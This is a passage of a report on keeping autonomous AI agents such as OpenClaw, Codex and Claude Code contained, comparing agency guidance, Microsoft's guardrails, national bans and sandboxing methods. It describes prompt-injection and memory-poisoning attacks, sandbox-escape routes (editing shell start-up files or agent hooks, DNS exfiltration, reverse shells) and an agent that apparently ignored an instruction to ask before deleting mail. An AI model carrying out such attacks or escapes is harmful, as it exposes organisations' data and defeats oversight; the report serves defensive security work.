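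The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value task. Taken literally, the limit on tasks would exclude most office uses of OpenClaw, since few work mailboxes are free of sensitive information. But the agencies also recommend that both several agents and a human approve high-stakes actions, which a company following the limit would never let an agent attempt. These recommendations fit together best if the limit is a starting point, and the agencies conclude by telling organisations to deploy agents in stages, beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks.

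The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and only the access its task requires. They recommend checking authorisation at every request, because a permission granted at start-up may be out of date by the time an attacker uses it. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges, and the people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need human approval.

The advice on isolation is that organisations should separate agents from other systems to limit the damage from a failure, put high-risk agents in their own domains, and deny agents write access to logs. It does not distinguish between laptops and servers. But an agent that runs under an employee's login would conflict with several of the recommendations, because it has no identity of its own and inherits access its task does not need.

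### Schemes that grade agents by autonomy and access

A company with dozens of agents needs a way to treat a calendar assistant differently from an agent that can transfer money. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud-computing company AWS, grades agents by agency and autonomy. Agency is the range of actions an agent may take, and autonomy is how far it may choose and carry out those actions without a person. An agent that can change many systems but needs approval for each change has high agency and low autonomy. The matrix combines the two into four scopes, illustrated with a meeting scheduler.

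| Scope | What the person does | How the scheduler behaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Starts the task and makes any change | Finds free times, which the person uses to book the meeting |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Approves every change | Suggests a time and sends the invitation after approval |
| 3. Supervised agency | Starts the task | Chooses a time and books it |
| 4. Full agency | Supervises from a distance | Notices in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet, and books a time without a request |

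The line between Scopes 2 and 3 matters most for a security team. AWS places a system in Scope 3 or higher if it can make even one change without a person approving that specific change. A general instruction such as "keep my inbox tidy" does not count as approval for each deletion.

AWS advises customers to start in Scope 2 and recommends more isolation as autonomy increases, starting with separate processes and adding containers and sandboxed tools. AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* recommends running agents in a restricted cloud environment instead of on a laptop. It recommends keeping that environment the same in every scope and adding AI-specific controls as autonomy grows. AWS sells such environments, so it has an interest in recommending them.

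Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) has a more direct bearing on where an agent can run. Meta lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these three properties in one session. An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously, and its actions should require human approval or some other reliable check. Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta as an inspiration, but Meta's third property is broader. An agent that can delete files but cannot send anything out would not have Willison's full trifecta, which concerns data theft, but it would still have property C.

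Meta gives the example of an email assistant that has all three properties because it reads incoming mail (A), searches the inbox (B) and sends replies (C). The developers could remove A by letting it process mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. They could also restrict C by requiring a person to check each draft, or by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients. Each change makes the assistant less useful in a different way.

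The rule also determines what a sandbox has to exclude. In Meta's example, a web research assistant may read any page and fill in forms because its browser runs in a restrictive sandbox without saved logins. Adding a mail token to that sandbox would restore property B, and the assistant would need supervision again even though it was still on the same computer. An internal coding agent can instead keep its access to production systems and change them with few human interruptions, but only if the company filters what the agent reads by author.

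Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that people may approve a warning without reading it. It also expects difficulty with background processes, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective, and this is a major limitation for software designed to run unattended.

The American standards agency NIST is preparing guidance that could carry more official weight, but it hasn't finished the part on agents. The guidance uses control overlays, which adapt security controls, such as those in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, to a particular use. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supplementary guidance. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for systems with several.

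As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Smith advises companies to align OpenClaw with the NIST controls. They can use the existing catalogue for access control, auditing and supply-chain risk, but they will have to decide how those controls apply to an agent.

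### Three invented systems as an illustration

This illustrative classification uses three invented systems. The first is a chat assistant that answers questions in a browser tab and has no tools. The second is a coding agent that a developer starts in the morning and closes in the evening. It asks before every edit or command. The third runs on an employee's laptop day and night, with permission to read, send and delete work mail and to run commands without asking.

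| System | Identity | Execution | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | The user's login to the chat service | None outside the conversation | Saved conversations |
| Supervised coding agent | The developer's account and repository login | Files and commands, after approval | Changed files and project instructions |
| Always-on mail agent | The employee's account and a lasting mail token | Mail and commands, without approval | Memory, schedule, skills and permission to use the mailbox |

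Few people disagree about how to classify the chat assistant. It runs no code and stores no credentials for other services, so Microsoft's label does not fit. Security teams have no agent program to block and no service account to review. AWS would put it in Scope 1. Someone could still paste confidential text into it, but companies already have rules about sharing data with outside services.

The coding agent is harder to classify. Its access looks much like the mail agent's. The main difference is that a developer approves the coding agent's actions, which Microsoft's three parts do not cover, so a team that used only those parts might impose nearly the same restrictions on both agents. AWS would put the coding agent in Scope 2 and the mail agent, which acts on its own schedule, in Scope 4. Under Meta's rule, the coding agent could have all three properties if it reads outside material,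 but it can continue with the developer's approval.

The other labels also apply inconsistently to the coding agent. Sophos's detection for OpenClaw would not cover it, although the agent's commands might trigger a rule meant to detect intruders. Smith's service-account procedure would have no separate account to review, because the agent uses the developer's. Turning off the agent's approval prompts and scheduling it to run overnight would move it from Scope 2 to Scope 4, which is why OpenAI recommends reassessing agents when their tools, data access or autonomy change.

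The labels conflict most over the mail agent. A team that considers it an unwanted application can block it. A team using Microsoft's label would remove it from the laptop and allow it, if at all, on an isolated machine with a dedicated account and harmless data. Smith would also run it on a separate machine, and would give it an owner and a formal review. Murphy would record it in an inventory and control it according to its behaviour. The standard set by OpenClaw's developers allows it on the laptop if only the employee can direct it. The Five Eyes agencies would object to the task itself, because a work mailbox contains sensitive information wherever the agent runs.

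Moving the mail agent to a separate virtual machine would settle only part of this disagreement. It would protect the laptop's files but not the mailbox, as in Summer Yue's case. If the agent kept the same mail token, it would still have all three of Meta's properties and remain in Scope 4.

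## The case for keeping agents off standard workstations

On 19 February 2026, Microsoft advised against running OpenClaw on standard workstations and added that for most environments the right decision may be not to deploy it at all. It also set minimum conditions for organisations that still want to test it. These conditions aim to limit what a successful attack can reach and how long its effects last, because Microsoft assumes that an agent exposed to outside content and extensions will eventually process something malicious.

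### Why some attacks will succeed

McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text. Language models have no equivalent, and McKerchar thinks it is unclear whether prompt injection can be solved. Filters may catch many attacks, but nobody can guarantee that they will catch all of them.

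Even a low failure rate adds up in software that works all day. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an agent reads 200 emails, web pages and messages on each of 250 working days, and that one in 10,000 of those items contains a hidden instruction that the model obeys. The chance of at least one successful attack in the year is then 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99%. A filter that stopped nine in ten of the attacks would reduce the chance to about 39%, which is still too high if one success can expose a customer database.

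A successful attack also does more damage on a standard workstation. The runtime sits beside the employee's files and saved logins, and OpenClaw even has a skill for the password manager 1Password. McKerchar warns that an attacker could use the employee's privileges as a foothold in the company's wider infrastructure. Recovery is also harder, because erasing an employee's laptop stops that person's work, whereas a company can erase a machine that holds only an agent at any time. If the agent shares the employee's account, investigators must also work out which of them did what.

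The argument is weaker for an agent that reads only a company's own documents and cannot install anything, because Microsoft's assumption depends on outside content and extensions. The argument also relies more on possible losses than on recorded ones. A company whose agents can access little of value could reasonably wait for better evidence before paying for separate machines.

### Microsoft's five guardrails

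Microsoft's "minimum safe operating posture" has five parts:

1. Isolation. Run OpenClaw in a dedicated virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system, or on a separate physical device that nobody uses for daily work. Treat the environment as disposable.
2. Dedicated credentials and non-sensitive data. Create accounts, tokens and datasets only for the agent, and replace the credentials regularly.
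3. Review of saved state. Check the agent's instructions and memory for unexpected permanent rules, newly trusted sources and changes in behaviour between runs.
4. Backup. Save copies of the agent's state so that a rebuild is quick.
5. Rebuild. Reinstall regularly, and immediately if the agent behaves strangely.

The guardrails depend on one another. Running the agent on a separate machine does not protect a mailbox it can open, and giving it dedicated accounts does not stop it from finding the employee's own logins on the disk of a laptop they use every day.

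Reviewing saved state is probably the hardest of the five to do well. An agent rewrites its notes as part of its normal work, so a reviewer has to find a harmful change among many ordinary ones. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example with two planted instructions. One tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. The other tells it to export any such collection to an external backup. A reviewer could accept either one on its own, but together they cause the agent to send the company's financial data to an attacker.

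Routine rebuilds are useful because they don't depend on anyone noticing a hidden change to the machine. Microsoft doesn't say how often to reinstall, review the state or replace credentials. If a company rebuilds the machine monthly, a hidden change could last up to a month, or longer if the company restores a backup that contains it.

In addition to the five guardrails, Microsoft recommends short-lived tokens, fixed versions of approved skills, outbound connections only to destinations the business needs, and a plan for cutting off the agent's machine and revoking its tokens. Malwarebytes' *OpenClaw* (2026) passes on much of this advice and sensibly suggests rehearsing the rebuild. But it says a container will do as well as a VM, while Microsoft names only a VM or a separate device in its first guardrail.

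### What to back up

Backing up only `.openclaw/workspace/` saves OpenClaw's working state without its credentials. Backing up the whole `.openclaw/` directory also saves the tokens, so the restored agent can log in to its services immediately. Microsoft warns that the full backup is more sensitive and may be unsuitable if the credentials have been compromised.

The better choice depends on why the company needs the backup. After a disk failure, the full copy is quicker to restore and brings back nothing harmful. After an attack, the full copy could bring back stolen tokens and any settings or scheduled tasks that the attacker changed. The workspace copy avoids this, but an administrator has to reconnect the accounts and recreate the schedule.

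The workspace copy can still contain traces of an attack. It includes `AGENTS.md` and the agent's memory, and therefore any instruction that an attacker planted there. It may also include malicious skills, or a password that the agent wrote in its notes. IMDA adds that recovery may have to extend to outside storage and online services that the agent could change. Taken together, the advice from Microsoft and IMDA suggests this order after a suspected attack:

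1. Disconnect the machine and revoke the agent's tokens at each service.
2. Build a new machine from a clean image.
3. Restore a workspace copy from before the suspicious behaviour began, and read its instructions and skills before starting the agent.
4. Check the connected accounts for new permissions, forwarding rules or other changes.
5. Issue new tokens and start the agent.

Memory poisoning can go unnoticed for weeks, so a company that keeps only its latest backup may have no suitable copy for step 3. Keeping several dated copies is an inexpensive solution if they contain no credentials.

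### Who else advises against ordinary workstations

McKerchar would allow OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data, a position about as strict as Microsoft's. He doubts that even companies with a high tolerance for risk and extensive AI experience could make it safe and still get much work out of it.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued its warning on 12 February, a week before Microsoft. The Dutch government repeated it in April in State Secretary Aerdts's answers to a member of parliament's written questions, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026). Aerdts urged people to be very restrained with experimental agents such as OpenClaw and not to use them on systems with privacy-sensitive or confidential data. This advice differs slightly from Microsoft's because it concerns the data more than the device. A spare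 laptop with a copy of the personnel files would meet Microsoft's first guardrail but not the Dutch advice.

Aerdts did not rule out autonomous assistants in government. Public bodies must assess the impact before they use generative AI, and whether an assistant is desirable depends on the context. A government-wide survey in 2025 found no sign of frequent use of such assistants, so Dutch ministries probably gave up little by holding back.

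China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, comes closest to Microsoft's wording. It first warned about OpenClaw on 10 March, saying that improper installation and use had already caused serious security concerns (CGTN, 2026). On 22 March, it published guidelines with the Cyber Security Association of China. They advise individual users to install the software only on dedicated devices or in isolated VMs or containers, to avoid everyday work computers, and not to give it administrator rights or sensitive personal data (Cui, 2026). The guidelines include separate advice for enterprises, cloud providers and developers.

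Cui also cites a Chinese security alert that OpenClaw's default settings let any outside address connect without a login. OpenClaw's documentation, however, describes a Gateway that accepts only local connections by default. The alert may describe older versions or ready-made cloud installations. The advice to keep agents off standard workstations does not depend on the alert, because a malicious skill or email can reach an agent even if outsiders cannot connect to it.

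### Bans and reported bans

Chinese state bodies reportedly went further than CNCERT. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes notices to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks. Some notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones using the company's network. Others only required prior approval. Staff at several organisations had to report existing installations so their superiors could check and possibly remove them.

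These details are less certain than the CNCERT guidelines. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026) says that two government bodies did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Tom's Hardware headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, describes a mixture of bans and approval rules as a single national ban. While China was restricting OpenClaw in sensitive offices, local governments in cities such as Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on it.

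Briefly's *Meta and Other Tech Companies Ban OpenClaw Over Cybersecurity Concerns* quotes a WIRED article in which an anonymous Meta executive says he warned his team that they could lose their jobs for installing OpenClaw on their usual work laptops. That is a strict rule for one team, but it does not establish a company-wide ban. *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (Sergey, 2026) also lists Google and the South Korean company Naver as having bans, without confirmation from either company.

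Two smaller companies spoke openly about restricting OpenClaw to gain time. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which quotes the same WIRED article, reports that the chief executive of Massive, a provider of internet proxy tools, warned his staff on 26 January, before any of them had installed the software. He called the policy "mitigate first, investigate second". Valere, another technology company, gave a team 60 days to investigate whether it could make OpenClaw secure enough for business, and planned to give up the software if it could not.

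### Cost, usefulness and hidden use

Running a VM for each agent is expensive because every VM needs memory, an operating system, updates and monitoring. A company that gave agents to 500 employees could have 500 more machines to maintain. This matters little for a pilot with five testers, the situation Microsoft's guardrails address, but it becomes a serious objection to separate VMs when a company wants agents for everyone.

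The restriction on data is harder to accept, since many people install OpenClaw to manage their own mail, calendar and files. An agent with an empty test mailbox cannot look up which iPad someone bought for their father. It can still research public web pages, test open-source code or draft documents from material that is not confidential. An employee could also forward selected messages to the agent's own address. But a company that follows the second guardrail strictly will learn little beyond whether OpenClaw works, including how useful it is in the office.

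The third objection is that employees will use the software anyway and hide it. McKerchar shares this concern, and Sergey, writing for Adversa AI, argues that companies need a security strategy instead of a ban. Both write for companies that sell security products, and neither measures how often bans lead to hidden use. Chinese officials seem to expect some hidden use. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) describes draft rules that cover "shadow agents", which employees deploy without approval. A ban may still reduce the number of agents on work computers, especially if the company offers an approved alternative.

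### Singapore's guarded experimentation

IMDA published its case study in May 2026 to support "safe and responsible experimentation" with OpenClaw. The study draws on Singapore's governance framework for AI agents and on the experience of government agencies and companies, including Grab, Tencent and Microsoft. IMDA expects companies to set clear limits on autonomous agents and hold people accountable for what the agents do, but it does not want companies to avoid the agents.

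IMDA's starting point is more permissive than Microsoft's, but IMDA does not consider the software any safer. It cites a database that listed more than 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April, including over 100 rated high severity and over 10 rated critical. The total explains why IMDA considers it essential to install updates promptly, but it does not measure how dangerous a current version is, because OpenClaw's developers had patched many of the vulnerabilities and heavy scrutiny finds more flaws in popular software.

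Many of IMDA's precautions match Microsoft's. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on primary work or personal devices that contain sensitive data. It recommends a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance, with dedicated credentials, and regards rebuilding as a normal control. It warns that containers or VMs alone may not isolate an agent sufficiently because containers share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), but this reason does not apply to VMs, which have their own kernels. For both, IMDA recommends adding controls on outbound connections, identity and logging.

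IMDA differs mainly in how it wants companies to decide what an agent may do. It distinguishes personal experiments, internal business use and public services, and recommends stronger safeguards as the risk rises. Agents can complete low-risk tasks alone, while a person approves payments, deletions of critical data and other serious or irreversible actions. IMDA also recommends using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything, which limits the damage any one agent can do. However, giving each agent its own VM would make the cost problem worse.

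IMDA wants the approval step enforced outside the model, because an agent may lose or bypass an instruction to ask first, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did with her inbox. The stop switch, network rules and logs should also be out of the agent's reach. The case study is more specific than Microsoft's guardrails about testing these limits. Before deployment, testers should ask the agent to do things it should not be able to do. They might tell it to "clean up the folder", then check that it shows a preview, waits for approval and behaves properly when someone refuses.

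This approach addresses the objection about hidden use fairly well, because employees get a permitted way to experiment, but it only partly addresses the objection about usefulness. IMDA acknowledges that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful and that users must give up some safety to provide it, yet it also tells them to keep sensitive data away from the agent. Its advice not to leave an agent unsupervised for long also limits software whose main attraction is that it works alone. IMDA gives no results from the contributors' own trials, so companies cannot tell how much protection the measures provided or how much work the restricted agents still did.

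Singapore's Cyber Security Agency turned the case study into shorter instructions two weeks later. Its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) tells organisations to keep the open-source version out of mission-critical environments and systems that handle sensitive data. It also advises them to check for themselves whether variants such as Nvidia's NemoClaw meet their security requirements.

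### Microsoft's position since February

Microsoft does not appear to have withdrawn its advice. In early September 2026, its February guidance still described OpenClaw as "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation", with no note of a revision.

Microsoft's products have changed more than its advice. On 2 June, its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced that OpenClaw now runs on Windows inside Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which limit what an agent can reach. The same day, Shteinberg (2026) announced in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that Microsoft Defender could find OpenClaw and other agents on managed computers. Microsoft has since extended Defender's blocking of malicious instructions to cover OpenClaw on Windows. It also offers settings that hinder unauthorised agents, though, as *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline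 in MS Intune* notes, Microsoft warns that these settings may not block every route and could disrupt legitimate programs.

Microsoft therefore now supports both companies that allow agents on workstations and those that want to keep them off. On an employee's daily laptop, the new containment still does not meet the first guardrail, because the two forms that Microsoft planned to release first separate the agent's process or user session but leave the agent on the same machine. Microsoft described OpenClaw as untrusted code in February. For agents that run untrusted external code, it recommends microVMs, small virtual machines with a stronger boundary, but in June these were only on its roadmap.

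A company that wants to follow the February advice with Microsoft's newer products can use Windows 365 for Agents, which runs the agent on a disposable cloud computer separate from the employee's device. The company would still have to give the agent its own accounts and keep sensitive data away from it.

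## The case for running agents on the workstation inside a sandbox

Microsoft's February advice suits coding agents poorly. These agents edit the files a developer is working on, run the developer's tests and use the compilers and package managers already on the machine. OpenAI considered running its coding agent, Codex, in Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's throwaway VM for Windows. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why OpenAI decided against it. The VM has a strong boundary, but the agent would have worked in an empty desktop, separate from the developer's tools and checkout (the local copy of the code), and OpenAI would have had to build a way to connect the two. Windows Sandbox is also unavailable on Home editions of Windows.

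OpenAI and Anthropic let the agent work on the developer's machine and use the operating system to restrict what it can do there. They have a commercial reason to prefer this, since an agent that had to run on a separate machine would be harder to sell.

### Approval fatigue

The main alternative to a sandbox is to ask the user before each action. In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read a file, or give the agent full access and approve nothing.

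Frequent approval prompts lose their value because people stop reading them. In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The guidance warns that users of coding agents can become habituated to prompts and approve risky actions without reviewing them. It does not quantify this risk, but the mechanism is plausible. A developer who has approved forty test runs in a morning will probably approve the forty-first, even if that command also uploads a file.

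An agent in a sandbox needs permission only for actions that reach outside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes how Codex reads files, makes edits and runs routine commands inside the sandbox without asking, and stops when a task requires something outside it. The user sees fewer prompts, and each one concerns something unusual. OpenAI also lets a second model review these requests in the user's place. This reduces interruptions further, but it again relies on a language model to judge text that an attacker may have influenced.

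### Why the operating system enforces the limits

A model may not follow an instruction such as "never touch files outside this folder", as Summer Yue apparently found with her inbox. A check in the agent runtime is more reliable because the runtime can refuse a command before it starts. But the runtime checks only the command's text. If a rule permits `npm test`, the project's test script can start a second program that uploads the developer's keys, and the runtime will not check that program. NVIDIA notes that attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a restricted one.

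The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or network connection, whichever program makes it, and enforces the sandbox's limits regardless of any justification the model gives. The limits on a process also apply to every process it starts.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, criticise commercial control tools for running in the same process as the agent they control, where they can inspect a tool's parameters but cannot restrict a child process that the tool starts. They also point out that system-level limits miss some attacks. An injected instruction in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about files or connections, and the operating system cannot distinguish an ordinary file write from one whose content comes from a poisoned memory. Zou and colleagues have a reason to stress this gap, because they propose their own software layer to fill it,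 but the point is sound. A sandbox reduces what a deceived agent can reach but does not make the agent harder to deceive.

### Isolation methods from weakest to strongest

Every program asks the kernel to open files, start processes and connect to the network. Sandboxing methods differ mainly in whether the agent uses the same kernel as the user's other programs and in how much of the computer the agent can see.

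**A separate user account** gives the agent its own login, so ordinary file permissions protect the employee's files. On Windows, for example, one user cannot read another's profile folder by default. The agent and the employee still share the kernel, installed programs, network connection and any folder open to all users.

Kernel-enforced rules restrict a process even if it runs under the employee's own account. On Linux, Landlock limits a process to listed files and folders. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, and can block those that open network connections. Bubblewrap uses namespaces to give a process a private view of the file system, other running processes and the network. On a Mac, Seatbelt enforces a written profile that covers files and network access.

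Developers often combine these tools, and the combinations change. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a Codex sandbox on Linux that used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Landlock as a legacy option that is lighter but less comprehensive. Kernel rules let the agent use the developer's real tools and files without a second operating system, but a flaw in the shared kernel could let the agent escape.

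**A container** also uses namespaces, and has its own file system and installed software. The agent sees only the folders that someone has mounted (made available inside the container). On Linux, the container shares the host's kernel. On a Mac, Docker runs containers inside a Linux VM, so they share the VM's kernel instead of the Mac's.

A container protects only what is outside it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if a developer runs Codex in a container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login. OpenAI recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories.

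A microVM has its own small Linux kernel. An attacker who controls everything inside it must also break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the VM, to reach the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that Amazon's cloud uses microVMs to run customers' code. The agent still shares the physical hardware and any mounted folder with the host.

**A full VM** runs a complete operating system, with a desktop if needed. It can run more kinds of software than a microVM, but takes more memory and maintenance. It also simulates more hardware, which gives an attacker more code to search for flaws, so its boundary is not necessarily harder to break than a microVM's. It ranks last here mainly because it separates the agent's whole working environment from the user's.

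| Method | What it blocks | What the agent still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Files that belong only to other users | Kernel, programs, network, open folders |
| Kernel rules | Any file access, system call or connection the rules forbid | Kernel, and everything the rules permit |
| Container | Files and processes outside the container | Kernel (the host's on Linux), mounted folders |
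| MicroVM | Direct access to the host's kernel, files and processes | Hardware, virtual machine monitor, mounted folders |
| Full VM | The same, with a separate desktop | Hardware, virtual machine monitor, any shared folders or clipboard |

The ranking describes the boundary but includes little about what people let through it. A microVM with the whole home folder mounted protects fewer documents than a strict Seatbelt profile. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt against microVMs, because which is stronger depends on the attack. Every method also needs a separate decision about network access, since a VM with an open connection can send out every file it holds.

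### Windows mechanisms

Wiesen found no Windows equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. AppContainer, the built-in sandbox for applications, is designed for programs whose resource needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent may call Git, Python or any other tool. Windows can also label files and programs by trust level, but labelling the workspace as low-trust would have let every low-trust program on the computer write there.

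OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. The first version ran commands under the user's account with a restricted token, the object Windows uses to determine what a process may do. A command could write to a file only if both the user and a special identity that OpenAI had created for the sandbox had permission. This worked for files, but OpenAI could restrict network access only by setting environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address, and a program could ignore them and connect directly.

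Windows Firewall could not block those connections for the sandboxed commands alone while they ran as the real user. The current version runs them under one of two new local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` or `CodexSandboxOnline`, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline`. A separate account provides only weak isolation by itself, but here it makes a strong network rule possible. The agent can still read the user's files, because OpenAI gives both accounts read access to the user's profile folder, which many tools need to work.

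Creating the accounts and firewall rules requires an administrator's approval. According to OpenAI's *Windows*, Codex falls back to the older version if company policy blocks the setup. A policy against new local accounts is a reasonable precaution on a managed laptop, but here it leaves the agent with weaker network isolation. A security team that allows Codex should check which version its machines run.

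Microsoft now offers developers a ready-made alternative in its execution containers, MXC, which became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. A developer writes down the agent's permissions in one configuration file, and MXC applies them through one of four kinds of container:

- Process containers are the lightest. They use AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.
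- Session containers give the agent a separate Windows account and desktop for longer tasks or work with graphical programs. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) explains that this also separates the agent from the user's clipboard and input devices, which reduces data leaks and attacks through the interface.
- WSL containers run Linux tools through the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a Linux environment inside Windows.
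- MicroVMs remain experimental.

MXC's process containers rely on the AppContainer mechanism that Wiesen had found too narrow. Microsoft seems to address this by helping developers discover which permissions an agent needs. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes a learning mode that blocks forbidden operations and records them, and a permissive mode that only records them. The records are available only for process containers on Windows. They should work well for an agent with repetitive tasks, but less well for one that needs a new tool every day.

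Codex already supports MXC, and Anthropic is among the companies that plan to, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026). Microsoft has postponed management through Intune, its tool for administering company computers, and the controls that would separate an agent's activity from the employee's. For now, a company depends largely on the rules each agent's developer wrote.

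### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use similar sandboxing mechanisms but have different defaults. The table covers their use on a developer's own computer and is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's pages.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Off until someone enables it | On |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
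| Linux | Bubblewrap, with optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows | Only inside WSL2, the current version of the Linux subsystem | OpenAI's Windows sandbox, or WSL2 |
| Reading files | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
| Writing files | Working folder and a temporary folder | Workspace, including temporary folders |
| Network | Asks about each new address | Off, and asks before a command connects |
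| Protected files in the workspace | Agent settings, skills, hooks, shell start-up files and some Git files | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules. Hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments) and local Model Context Protocol servers run with the user's full access. To put all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container, a VM or Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

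Two other defaults can leave people less protected than they expect. Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing, and the agent may ask to repeat a blocked command outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both behaviours and require the sandbox for every developer, but Claude Code then refuses to start on native Windows. Developers can still make more folders writable and exempt commands from the sandbox, because Anthropic gives administrators no way to lock those settings centrally.

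The broad read access in both products is a weakness. Anthropic warns that its default lets commands read credential files. Users of either product can block access to chosen paths, and OpenAI recommends doing this for local secrets, but users have to know where the secrets are.

Keeping data on the machine depends largely on network rules. Claude Code sends each connection through a proxy that checks the requested host name but, by default, does not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. If a user permits all of `github.com`, a malicious script may be able to upload stolen files there. Anthropic acknowledges that its sandbox "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

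### NVIDIA's controls and the attacks they stop

NVIDIA's Red Team considers three controls mandatory, and its reasons come from attacks that indirect prompt injection makes possible.

1. Restrict network connections. This stops a hijacked agent from sending out source code or keys, and from opening a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. NVIDIA also recommends limiting name lookups to trusted servers, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the names a program looks up.
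2. Block writes outside the workspace. Commands in `~/.zshrc` run whenever the user opens a terminal, so one added line lets the attacker run code outside the sandbox. Changed addresses in `~/.gitconfig` can redirect private data to the attacker. A fake copy of Python in the user's program folder would run the next time someone called Python.
3. Block writes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace. Hooks and start-up commands for local servers often run outside the sandbox, so a sandboxed command that could edit them could escape. If the agent commits a poisoned hook to a shared repository, it can affect everyone who clones the code.

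NVIDIA says users should not be able to approve exceptions to the third control, and only a person editing the file directly should be able to change it. Users may approve individual exceptions for network connections and most other writes outside the workspace.

NVIDIA also recommends six further controls:

| Recommended control | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Block reads outside the workspace | An attacker's search for keys and information about the machine |
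| Sandbox the entire code editor and everything it starts, preferably under a separate user | Hooks, skills and local servers that would otherwise run unrestricted |
| Use a microVM, a full VM or a similar method with its own kernel | Escape through a flaw in the shared kernel |
| Ask again each time an action would cross the boundary | Reuse of an old approval for a new attack |
| Supply secrets without giving them to the agent | Theft of keys from the agent's environment |
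| Clean or replace the sandbox regularly | Build-up of code and secrets from earlier tasks |

The sandbox policy has four levels. The company blocks access to critical files, and no user can override that. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Specific exceptions allow actions such as reading one key for the company's code server. Everything else requires a separate approval.

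Codex's defaults come close to the three mandatory controls. Claude Code with its sandbox enabled also covers them for shell commands, but its approvals are looser. When a user accepts a new address, Claude Code allows it for the rest of the session, whereas NVIDIA considers it inadequate to approve an action once and let it run many times. If Git fails because it needs to replace a protected configuration file, Claude Code may offer to run the command outside the sandbox, which is the kind of approval NVIDIA wants to prevent.

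NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel, while Microsoft requires a VM or a separate device for OpenClaw. The difference makes sense because NVIDIA wrote about coding agents with a developer nearby to answer the occasional prompt. OpenClaw may work all night with nobody there, so its operator must either refuse every exception or grant them all in advance.

### SideKernel

Virtualisation is harder to recommend for workstations because people find it troublesome. In an October 2026 paper, Prasakis, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes SideKernel, a course project he built to make a microVM feel like an ordinary Mac terminal.

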